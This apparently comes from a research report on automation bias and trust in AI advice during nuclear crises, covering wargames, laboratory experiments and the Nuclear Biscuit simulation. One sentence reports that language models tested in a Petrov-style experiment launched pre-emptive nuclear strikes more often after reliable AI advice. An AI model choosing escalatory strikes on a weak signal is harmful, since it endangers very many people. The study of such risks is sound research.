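Players had shown a similar reluctance in 2019, in eight exercises that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, held with researchers from the University of California, Berkeley. Nearly 150 people took part in all, from senior policy experts to young nuclear scholars and operators. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the project, known as On the Radar. Reddie co-wrote both this report and the one on BOUNDAR(ies), so the two are not fully independent.

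These exercises were about gathering information in a crisis, and AI was only one of the tools. Five used a scenario set in 2024, in which China demanded that Taiwan withdraw its navy from the Taiwan Strait. US ships nearby had lost reliable satellite navigation, and several American satellites had stopped sending pictures. The other three began later in a crisis, after North Korea had seized 50 South Korean marines and sent troops 20 kilometres into the South.

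In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways to gather more information, and a policy team playing senior US officials voted on each proposal. The technology team could answer questions but not vote. Hersman and colleagues report how often the policy teams approved each type of tool:

| Tool | Approved, China | Approved, North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| AI analysis software | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
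| Uncrewed aircraft | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Spying through unknown software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Compact sensors placed on the ground | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not design the exercises to produce repeatable data. The published figures for crewed aircraft and underwater vehicles in the North Korean scenario also contradict each other. But the approvals for AI are striking, because *When Is More Actually Less?* (Hersman and Stadler, 2019), written after the first five exercises, names AI among the technologies that players hesitated to trust.

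The two accounts are compatible if players were willing to run the software without believing everything it produced. The project's description of AI analysis tools includes programs that search large amounts of video, images and intercepted signals and flag items for human analysts. Such tools offer hypotheses, which is how technical players in BOUNDAR(ies) preferred to use AI. The policy teams also set conditions, such as that operators must have tested the AI before the crisis and established high confidence in it. Some BOUNDAR(ies) players were less strict and were willing to use the crisis itself as the test.

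Analysis software also does not have to enter anyone's territory, and the policy teams cared more about this than about how a tool worked. They were reluctant to cross recognised borders even when the information would have been valuable, and they restricted most uncrewed flights to allied or international airspace. They were less worried about disputed areas, where they preferred to collect information openly so that a flight could also show resolve. Some groups wanted crewed aircraft for these flights, although the technology teams thought uncrewed ones could do almost all the work at less risk.

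The caution was reasonable because, as Hersman and colleagues explain, the target of surveillance may be unable to tell it from preparation for an attack. An armed drone can look like an unarmed one, and the techniques for spying on a computer network closely resemble those for disabling it. If North Korea believed that the United States could find and destroy its mobile missiles, it might treat any American surveillance aircraft as part of an attempt to do so. Policy teams were especially wary of entering an adversary's command networks because they could find no good way to separate nuclear networks from conventional ones.

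Recent events and publicity also affected the votes. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and a group that met afterwards spent much of its time discussing the danger of losing another. Players considered underwater vehicles less provocative than aircraft, partly because the public would be less likely to hear about a loss. In the China scenario, policy teams approved fixed underwater sensor nets all four times the technology teams offered them, but approved more intrusive autonomous vehicles only a third of the time.

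The technology teams found some of these decisions irrational. They expected the tools to work and wanted to gather as much information as possible, while the policy teams tended to assume that unfamiliar tools would fail. The policy teams complained that the technologists could not say what one tool would reveal that a less risky one would not. Hersman and Stadler worry that the policy teams' caution could force leaders to "fly blind" and miscalculate. Discounting accurate information can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Still, a policy team that refuses a drone flight because China might shoot the drone down may have complete confidence in the drone's cameras, so its vote is evidence of fear of escalation and only weak evidence about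 trust in machines.

Familiarity might reduce the distrust that remains. Hersman and colleagues recommend introducing officials to new tools before a crisis, because unfamiliar tools attract extra scrutiny during one. Wehsener and colleagues are less sure whether officials need to know more about AI themselves or just need access to people who do. Horowitz (2026) suggests that people may become less likely to over-rely on AI as they gain knowledge and experience, so officials who learn more about it might not trust it more.

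Policy teams in the CSIS exercises were at first sceptical of pseudosatellites, which are aircraft or airships that stay above one area for long periods. Talking to experts on the technology teams changed some minds, and the policy teams approved pseudosatellites in five votes out of six. It is hard to say whether their judgement had improved, because the experts who reassured them were also proposing the tool. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

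## Experiments in which people followed a wrong machine warning

To measure how often people follow wrong machine advice, researchers use experiments on individuals rather than tabletop exercises. They control what advice each participant gets and whether it is right, so they can measure over-reliance, which in an exercise they can only observe in the group's discussion. The experts in BOUNDAR(ies) said they doubted machine advice, but in several of the experiments a sizeable share of participants accepted it despite contrary evidence in front of them.

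### The Petrov-style experiment

The experiment closest to nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a situation modelled on Stanislav Petrov's, in which a machine warns of an attack but the other data do not support the warning.

The 113 participants each read five scenarios of a crisis between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. Some indicators were harmless, such as a report of no abnormalities, and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean a switch to secure channels before an attack. For each scenario, participants had one minute and 45 seconds to read it, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive strike.

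A control group saw only the 25 indicators. The other two groups also saw a risk assessment based on the same indicators, which they believed came from a language model trained on military and nuclear material. Tao had manipulated the assessments.

The first four scenarios, in random order, served as practice. After each one, participants learned whether North Korea had launched, so they could judge their own accuracy and the AI's. The AI's estimate roughly matched the outcome every time for one group, but for the other it once gave a clearly excessive estimate in a low-risk scenario. In the fifth scenario, the indicators looked low-risk, but the AI reported a 67 per cent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

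| Group | Launched in the fifth scenario | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that was reliable in practice | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI that failed once in practice | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit the percentages and the total of 113 in Tao's summary. The figures show that launches rose when the AI had been reliable, although one heading in the summary puts the rise after an AI failure. Tao also ran the experiment on two language models, which likewise launched more often after reliable AI advice.

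The reliable AI changed people's beliefs as well as their actions. Participants who had seen it succeed four times raised their own estimates of the danger, while those who had seen it fail gave estimates close to the control group's. These estimates predicted launch decisions well, and people typically became willing to launch once they put the chance of attack at about 61 per cent. The AI's figure was slightly higher, at 67 per cent, so participants who adopted it would have launched by their own standard, without treating the recommendation as an order. The AI gave the figure and the recommendation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

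A threshold of 61 per cent is low. By the earlier rule for weighing a false alarm against a missed attack, it implies that striking a country that was not about to attack is only about one and a half times as bad as failing to strike one that was. A president who required near-certainty could believe the machine just as much and still not launch.

The comparison with Petrov is also loose. Tao's participants assessed a forecast, which is closer to strategic warning than to a report of missiles in flight, and unlike Petrov, they made the launch decision themselves.

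### Over-reliance on AI or on any adviser

More than two-thirds of the people with the reliable AI declined to launch. Their rate differed from the control group's by about 23 percentage points. The groups were small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 5 to 41 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Most participants were not people who might work in a command post. In the sample, 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise, 9 per cent had a military affiliation and 7 per cent knew about nuclear security. The result also depends on a single scenario, whose wording might have made the AI's estimate unusually believable.

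How much of the effect was error is also debatable. The AI had no information that the participants lacked, so it could only help by reading the indicators better. But a participant who had seen it succeed four times out of four, and who had about four seconds for each indicator, could reasonably suspect that it had detected something they had missed.

Tao acknowledges a more basic problem, which is that no group received the same assessment from a human analyst. Participants may have deferred to the adviser because it had a good record, not because it was a machine. One reason to suspect this is that the West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for a human as for an AI.

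In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, and then asked them how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the next recommendation was to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. These cadets were not following a wrong warning, because a moral dilemma has no correct answer to check. Still, a trusted human analyst would plausibly have swayed Tao's participants about as much as the AI did.

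Tao gives reasons why over-reliance might be smaller in a real crisis than in the experiment. People may follow a machine to save effort, and someone deciding whether to start a nuclear war would presumably make the effort. Senior leaders may also be more sceptical of AI than the participants were, or more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But stress, complexity and time pressure would make careful thought harder. A real system might combine thousands of signals that nobody could re-read in time, and its users might have seen it work for years.

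Some experimental evidence supports the worry about signals that people cannot re-read. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer.

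When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67 per cent in an online one with 423. In the laboratory, their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they never learned whether its answers were right. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident in them. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was nothing like real targeting. No group had a human adviser. People followed the robot's random advice much more often than Tao's participants followed the false warning, probably in part because Holbrook's participants could no longer check the evidence.

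### West Point cadets compared with the public

Kahn and colleagues also compared the West Point cadets with 702 civilians from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run on 9,000 adults in nine countries. These were the participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task, identifying aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and then classified ten aircraft. The advice they received was wrong about half the time.

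The researchers measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer given by the AI in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Counting only rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

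The cadets were therefore less than half as likely to follow the AI into an error, but the comparison is not entirely fair. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People who can hardly do a task have good reason to take advice, even from a source they know little about. The gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, though five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

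The cadets did not seem any better than civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. Both figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The paper describes them as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Those should be about half of the rounds with AI advice, since the advice was right or wrong at random. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received AI advice about 524 times, which is close to the 516 rounds in the analysis. If the analysis did include every round with AI advice, many of the apparent rejections came from people who already had the right answer.

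The task does not resemble nuclear warning, in which an officer usually sees a processed report of something thousands of kilometres away. The cadets could see the aircraft and compare it with a guide. They also made many similar judgements in a few minutes, with no launch decision at the end, whereas a real crew may wait years for a serious alarm. The study is better evidence about people who identify aircraft for air defence. It is mainly relevant to nuclear crews because it shows that a military group can be less prone to automation bias than civilians of the same age.

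It is unclear whether experienced officers would behave like cadets. In the French study *Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), 37 student military pilots and 37 operational pilots chose between a human aid and an AI aid in a simulated ground-attack mission, after being told how reliable each aid was. When the two were equally reliable, both groups preferred the human, and the operational pilots had the stronger preference. A warning centre staffed by veterans might therefore have more trouble with staff dismissing machine warnings than with staff blindly accepting them.

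Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did. However, in the adjusted comparison, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so lessons about AI may not be the cause.

A little knowledge of AI might increase reliance on it. In the nine-country experiment, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes prompted by correct advice, so they measure reliance, not error. Very few people were at the expert end (only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly), so the fall in reliance among experts is less certain than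 it appears. Even so, a short introductory course on AI could make a warning crew trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

### Training crews with machine failures

Tao infers that seeing a failure restores independent judgement, and suggests that simulated failures in training might be enough to protect operators. The launch rates fit the inference, since the group that had seen the AI fail launched about as often as the group without AI. But the groups had only 44 and 34 people, so the true difference between their launch rates could be about 13 percentage points in either direction. Seeing the failure may also have led participants to guess that the experiment was about faulty AI.

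Older laboratory work makes the basic effect more credible. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. The students had learned to find the faults by hand, and the researchers had told them that the software was imperfect and to always check it. At the end of the session, the software gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a failure at the start.

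Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested 23 students in a similar simulation but with a different failure. During training, half of the students used software that twice raised no alarm when a fault occurred. The others were told that the software could fail, but theirs worked perfectly throughout training. In the test afterwards, the software missed two faults and later gave a wrong diagnosis.

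| Experiment | Failure seen in practice | Error in the test | Had not seen a failure | Had seen a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | False high-risk estimate | Launching after a false high-risk estimate | 31.4% | 9.1% |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Accepting a wrong diagnosis | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed faults | Overlooking the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
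| Bahner and colleagues | Missed faults | Accepting a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms kept a closer watch when the software was silent, but they were no better at checking what it reported. For a warning crew, a missed fault is like an undetected attack, and a wrong diagnosis is like a false alarm. A crew that has practised only with false alarms may therefore still rely too much on the system when it shows no warning. Tao's experiment could not reveal this limit because it used the same kind of failure in practice and in the test. Trainers would need to include both kinds, and probably corrupted data as well.

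These experiments provide little evidence about how long the protection lasts. In the 2010 study, students who had seen an early failure regained their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking nearly all the relevant data throughout the two-hour session. This is encouraging, although a crew might have to stay vigilant for years between training and an actual false alarm. Among students who had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 3 of 22 after 20 correct ones. They were no more likely to accept it after a longer run of correct diagnoses, which counts slightly against Tao's fear that trust would harden over time.

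People can look at the raw data and still miss a machine's mistake. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every display they needed to discover it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of them remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A procedure that requires an officer to open the radar display before confirming a satellite alarm could fail in the same way. It would probably be safer to have the officer state what the radar shows, preferably to a colleague who has not yet seen the machine's conclusion.

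Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, are more pessimistic about training. They conclude that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". A fifth of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis despite instructions to check, and two students made that mistake even after seeing a failure. Failure training is worth doing because it seems to reduce the problem a good deal, but the warning system should still be safe when an officer believes a false alarm.

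Training could also make people trust the AI too little. None of Tao's scenarios tested whether people who had seen the AI fail would still believe it when it was right and they had misread the data. They may have recovered their judgement or stopped listening to the AI, and the launch rate would be the same either way. If they had stopped listening, the training would have removed the benefit of the system along with the danger. A useful course would therefore mix false warnings with true ones that the crew would otherwise miss, and score how often the crew accepts false warnings and rejects true ones.

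Having the system fail in one of four practice scenarios is a reasonable way to make failure vivid, but an officer who took that as the normal failure rate would greatly underestimate the reliability of a well-tested system.

The simulated failures also have to stay out of the live system, or the training could cause a false alarm like the one in November 1979.

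## Group decisions and selective trust in machine advice

Groups in a nuclear crisis simulation tended to accept a machine's output when it matched what they already thought and to set it aside when it did not. The simulation took place at a workshop held by the London-based European Leadership Network (ELN), and *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports the results. This selective trust differs from both the general distrust that players voiced in BOUNDAR(ies) and the deference of individuals who followed a false warning. It may help to explain both, although the evidence for it is thin.

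### One crisis played three times

The ELN calls its simulation a digital twin, an engineering term for a virtual model kept up to date with live data. *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such models of nuclear decision-making and feeding them current intelligence. The workshop used only an early prototype that ran one fixed scenario. It was closer to a tabletop exercise on a computer than to a copy of a real command system.

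Each group played the scenario three times. In the first round, the groups had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. The second round added AI-made misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added automated warnings. Before the group discussed and made a decision, the warnings marked points where bias might be entering it, but they made no recommendations. Afterwards, the groups compared the three outcomes and said where they thought bias had appeared.

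The organisers deliberately made the information ambiguous, using partial satellite images and intercepted messages of unclear origin. Participants also had an AI decision-support tool that displayed predictions and threat warnings. Pogrebna and Paul do not say in which rounds the tool was available. This omission matters because a group might reasonably treat advice from its own side's system very differently from a rival's attempt to deceive it with a deepfake.

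### How the groups used machine output

Before any machine gave them advice, many participants already assumed that a conciliatory gesture from the rival would be a trick, and cited *maskirovka*, the Russian tradition of military deception. They also saw their own side's nuclear posture as plainly defensive. One participant admitted that they saw caution on their own side as discipline but suspected a provocation when the rival was cautious.

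Participants expected real leaders to fill gaps in the intelligence with assumptions that fitted such beliefs. They thought that once a group has a working interpretation, it may dismiss alternatives simply because they complicate a decision already under way.

When output from the AI tool fitted their interpretation, groups treated it mainly as reassurance. "It confirmed what we were already thinking", one participant said. They were more likely to ignore contradictory output than to investigate it. Few groups could say when someone would stop to ask what the model assumed, what data it lacked or how they would notice an error.

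A group that behaves this way shows automation bias when it accepts agreeable output unchecked, and algorithm aversion when it dismisses unwelcome output that deserved attention. It can do both within an hour without changing its general opinion of AI. An observer who only counted how often the group followed the machine could miss this. If half the outputs matched the group's view, the group would follow the machine half the time and appear to have balanced judgement.

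Selective trust could greatly distort a group's estimate of the risk of attack. Suppose a group puts the chance that a rival is preparing to attack at 60 per cent, then receives five independent reports from software that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack is coming. One report indicates an attack and four indicate none. If the group weighed all five equally, its estimate would fall to about 2 per cent. If it counted only the report it agreed with, its estimate would rise to 86 per cent. More reports would make the problem worse, because each gives the group another chance to find one that supports its view. Even if no attack were coming, the chance that at least one of the five reports indicated an attack would be 67 per cent.

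Some selectivity is reasonable, however, because people who do not know how reliable a machine is can judge it partly by whether it contradicts what they have strong grounds to believe. Suppose a group is 95 per cent sure that no attack is coming, and thinks its software is equally likely to be sound (right 80 per cent of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If the software reports an attack, the group should lower its estimate of the chance that the software is sound from 50 to about 32 per cent. But it should also raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 to about 9 per cent, and look for the cause of the disagreement. The workshop cannot show how much of the groups' selectivity was unreasonable, because its organisers did not set out to evaluate a particular model's accuracy.

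The participants thought that people who were unsure of themselves might be an exception, relying heavily on the machine instead of using it to confirm a view. Holbrook and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulated drone experiments.

### Confident speakers and senior people

According to Pogrebna and Paul, confident speakers often influenced decisions more than data did. Even in these informal groups, participants tended to defer to people who sounded sure of themselves or seemed to have technical expertise. Participants found it hard to reopen a provisional consensus, because objecting was socially difficult when everyone else wanted to move on. Some recalled military and intelligence staff telling leaders what those leaders wanted to hear. But in many of the groups, participants actively disagreed.

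Hierarchy could make selective trust worse. If a general says early on that the rival's missile movements mean an attack, a machine estimate of a 70 per cent chance of attack will seem to confirm it. A junior analyst with doubts would then have to contradict both the general and the machine. If the general had called the movements a drill, the same estimate might have seemed like a software fault.

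Software could also help the analyst by raising the objection first. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 48 people in South Korea, split into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a quarter of the promised payment. The groups discussed promotions and business contracts by online chat, once on their own and once with a language model that argued against the emerging consensus after about every eight messages.

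The juniors' average rating of how safe they felt speaking up rose from 3.67 to 4.08 on a seven-point scale, but the change was not statistically significant. With only 12 juniors, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The seniors' average was about 6 throughout. Everyone was more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the software intervened, but Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were better, and higher satisfaction does not show that they were.

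Group pressure can help people use a machine well. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, studied teams of mostly four to six workers who used an algorithm when deciding on investigations. Observations of their discussions suggested that colleagues' encouragement helped keep the tool in use and contributed to its benefits. The experiment included no workers deciding alone, so it cannot show that teams used the algorithm better than individuals would have.

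### Dashboards and the fear of acting too late

The ELN's decision-support tool presented its output with graphs, sliders and confidence intervals. Participants thought this visual clarity made the output more credible, even when they could not tell how the tool had produced it. Some trusted it too much ("the AI gave us confidence"), while others complained that they did not know what the tool was optimising for.

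Numerical probabilities could mislead in a similar way, since leaders might treat a model's estimate as an objective fact. A confidence interval should help by showing uncertainty, but it covers only the uncertainty that the model was built to measure. For example, an estimate of 70 per cent, give or take five, does not show whether someone has tampered with the data.

The timing of the output may matter as much as its content. Several groups imagined that a new warning on the screen could interrupt a discussion and change its subject, whatever the warning was about. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on safety and regulatory review, Stein (2026) says that reviewers who routinely receive AI output before forming their own judgement gradually change how they review, and find it hard to notice the change. Stein adds that people may read a system's silence as evidence that nothing is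 wrong, when the system may be unable to detect the problem. A group that expects no attack would then take a blank screen as further confirmation.

As a precaution, each member could write down an estimate before the machine's figure appears. This would show how much the figure changed each member's estimate, and it would record junior members' views before a senior member spoke, though the group could still dismiss the figure.

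Participants also thought leaders would worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, partly because later generations might judge hesitation harshly. A leader might therefore act "just in case", and options that allow more time would look irresponsible. Some participants were uncomfortable with this reasoning but conceded that institutions often reward escalation.

Fear of being blamed for hesitating affects the decision differently from trust in the machine. A leader with this fear has more to lose personally from missing a real attack, so acting seems justified at a lower probability of attack. The leader may then act on an alarming estimate without believing it any more than a calmer colleague does.

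Reassuring output can be dangerous too. One participant noted that a prediction that conflict was unlikely could tempt leaders into riskier moves. A group that already wanted to take a firm stand might welcome the prediction as confirmation that it could do so safely.

### What the bias warnings changed

The organisers asked participants whether the automated warnings had affected the quality of decisions, the group's dynamics or the perceived risk, but Pogrebna and Paul do not report the answers. They also do not report the groups' choices in each round, so readers cannot work out whether the warnings changed anything.

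The warnings came from a framework that Bianco and Paul (2024) had written for governments in *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) describes two parts, guardrails (such as training, best practices and pledges by states) and a checklist of open-ended questions for identifying risks. An official can spend weeks on such a question, but in a simulated crisis the group would have had to deal with it before its next decision.

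The European Leadership Network's *Technological complexity and risk reduction* (2024) says that a two-day workshop on prototype simulations in October 2024 supported the framework's measures. This general endorsement by experts does not show that groups decided differently when they saw the warnings.

Such warnings might not help much. A warning about bias is itself machine advice, so a group might accept it when it seemed to describe a colleague's mistake and ignore it when it challenged the group's consensus. The ELN's warnings also flagged places where bias could plausibly enter, which in a nuclear crisis is nearly everywhere. A warning that appears at almost every step carries little information, like an alarm that is often false. A more specific prompt might be more useful, such as asking the group what evidence would change its mind.

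### How strong the workshop's evidence is

Every group played the rounds in the same order, so by the third round the participants had already played the crisis twice. If they became more careful, the reason may have been the bias warnings or their memory of the earlier rounds. Fatigue could also have made them less careful. Varying the order would help, but a group that has seen the warnings can't forget them, so it would be better to assign separate groups to each condition.

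Pogrebna and Paul do not report the number of participants or groups, or how often groups accepted or dismissed the AI's output. Readers therefore cannot tell whether selective trust appeared in nearly every group or in a few memorable discussions.

Much of the evidence is participants' informed speculation about what real leaders "might" do under pressure. The remark that the AI had confirmed a group's thinking, however, seems to describe something that happened during the workshop. The summary says the workshop showed that trust was highly selective, which is more than these discussions can support. Participants had also been asked to look for bias, so it is less surprising that they found so much of it.

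The participants came from the younger leaders' network run by the European Leadership Network (ELN). They included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers, but few are likely to have advised a head of government in a crisis. The ELN's *Nuclear and New Technologies* describes an earlier workshop with 20 former senior practitioners, including NATO secretaries general and military chiefs. These practitioners wanted to keep humans in the loop and were conservative about changing the decision process. The ELN says that younger experts had a different perspective and different expectations of the technology.

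Nationality may also have mattered. The European Leadership Network's *Building bridges for security and cooperation* (2024) reports that members from Russia and Belarus attended the younger network's 2024 annual gathering. But Pogrebna and Paul list workshop participants only from Britain, the European Union, North America and Australia. People from allied countries may have shared the suspicions that the machine then seemed to confirm.

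Both authors had a stake in the project. Pogrebna headed the institute that developed the prototype with the ELN, and Paul co-wrote the framework behind the warnings. Such ties are common in small research projects and do not make the findings wrong, but they make independent replication more valuable than usual.

### Why experts, individuals and groups reacted differently

The experts in BOUNDAR(ies) were distrustful, the ELN's groups trusted selectively, and the Petrov-style experiment had a 31.4 per cent launch rate after a reliable AI's false warning. These results come from very different settings.

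| | BOUNDAR(ies) | Petrov-style experiment | ELN workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played | Senior officials and AI researchers | Mostly people without relevant expertise | Younger professionals |
| The machine's record | Players asked for accuracy figures and did not get them | Four successes, or three and a failure | None reported |
| Whether the advice agreed with the players | Not reported | It contradicted the other evidence | Sometimes |
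| Whether they could discuss it | Yes | No | Yes |

The AI's track record probably explains much of the variation in trust. Individuals deferred mainly when they had never seen the AI fail, and the experts, who had no record to judge it by, withheld their trust. If the ELN's groups had no record either, they may have judged the AI's advice by whether it matched their own views, because they had no better sign of its quality.

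In the Petrov-style experiment, the AI's warning contradicted the other evidence, but participants saw both before they gave their own estimates, so they could adopt the AI's figure without admitting a mistake. The ELN's groups had often already settled on an interpretation, and changing it would have meant reopening an argument.

The effect of discussion is less clear. In BOUNDAR(ies) the AI researchers raised doubts that officials might not have thought of, while in the ELN workshop discussion seems to have strengthened some groups' existing views. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups relied on AI more than individuals did. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from several AIs switched to the AIs' answer more readily when the AIs agreed with one another. Switching was usually right in that task, but in a nuclear crisis it could be a mistake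 if the AIs relied on the same satellite data.

Expertise may matter too, but it is the hardest explanation to test because researchers cannot assign it to participants. They can only compare existing groups, as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets and civilians, and such groups differ in many ways besides expertise.

An experimental wargame could test the explanation based on the machine's record. Each group would first write down its estimate of the chance of attack. Software would then report whether the rival was preparing to attack, with the researchers choosing the answer at random. Half of the groups would receive test results showing that the software was right 80 per cent of the time, and the other half would receive no record.

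A group that starts at 60 per cent and believes the test results should move to 86 per cent if the machine reports preparations and to 27 per cent if it reports none. A group that moves to 86 per cent after a report of preparations but stays near 60 per cent after a report of none is trusting the machine selectively. If the explanation is right, this pattern should be much weaker among the groups that know the record. Researchers could measure the effect of discussion by giving the same task to individuals.

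Some groups should receive the same reports from a human analyst, because selective trust may have little to do with machines. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions on AI advice, points out that people also discount advice from other people and overuse it when it is bad.

Such a test would need many more players than the exercises have had. If researchers counted launch decisions and expected a difference as large as the one between the two AI groups in the Petrov-style experiment, they would need about 50 groups in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With five people to a group, two conditions would require 500 people. Comparing probability estimates would probably take fewer, because an estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no decision. Even so, researchers would have to rely mostly on students and junior officers. They could then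 run a handful of senior groups to see whether the effect was in the same direction.

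## Decision time, alert levels and delegated launch authority

Two presidents who trust a warning equally may respond differently if one has 15 minutes to decide and the other has several hours. How exercise organisers choose to represent time therefore affects what they can learn.

### How exercises represent minutes

In an exercise with a running clock, players watch the time run down as new information arrives, and at zero they permanently lose an option. Observers can see what players fail to do under pressure, such as asking whether a second sensor has detected anything, and how many minutes pass before anyone thinks of it. But the players are also learning the simulation, so they waste some minutes that a president who knew the room and the procedure would not.

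In a timed move, the organisers stop the scenario and give players a fixed period to decide, as Tao did with the 105-second limit. Organisers can easily give different groups different limits, which makes this the best method for measuring the effect of time itself. But because nothing new happens during the move, this method can't show whether a council would wait for the radar report.

The simplest method is to discuss a short decision window without a time limit. The facilitator says that the missiles will land in ten minutes, and the players talk for an hour about what they would do. This is a good way to collect the players' reasons and find gaps in a procedure. But it probably makes decision-makers look more careful than they would be in a real crisis, because in an hour someone will think of checks that nobody would remember in ten minutes.

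### The Nuclear Biscuit simulation

The best-known timed exercise is the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which one person plays a US president facing a missile warning. It is named after the card that carries the president's codes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, designed it with Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute. *Virtual Reality and Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (Weiner, 2020) linked the project to the old criticism that vulnerable land-based missiles lead to launch on warning, and so perhaps to war by mistake.

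*'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021) is a reporter's first-hand account of playing the exercise. A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military aide takes the president to an underground situation room. A voice reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. The missiles are thought, with high confidence, to be heading for the United States, most likely for its missile silos, and would kill an estimated two million Americans. On a screen, a general points to a countdown, which showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds in Borger's session. The general says the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the president has not decided when the countdown reaches zero.

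The aide then lays out three options:

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | Missile silos, main submarine and bomber bases | 5–15 million |
| Full-scale strike on nuclear forces | A larger attack on the same kinds of target | 10–25 million |
| Widest strike | Also war industries and the Russian leadership | 30–45 million |

The siren distracted Borger for a few minutes before Borger remembered that a president could order someone to turn it off. When Borger asked whether a cyber attack could have caused the warning, the aides said it was impossible to know. The national security adviser, who had been stuck in traffic, recalled a briefing about an attempted attack on the warning network. Borger rejected all three options, and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed. An adviser suggested delegating launch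 authority to the vice president in case Borger was dead by then.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had picked one of the three options and that very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles gives a lower figure, saying that two-thirds chose to launch, even when warned that the alarm might be false. The figures may cover different groups of participants. Riles also puts the time to decide at seven or eight minutes, compared with 15 in other accounts, perhaps because the shorter figure leaves out the briefing.

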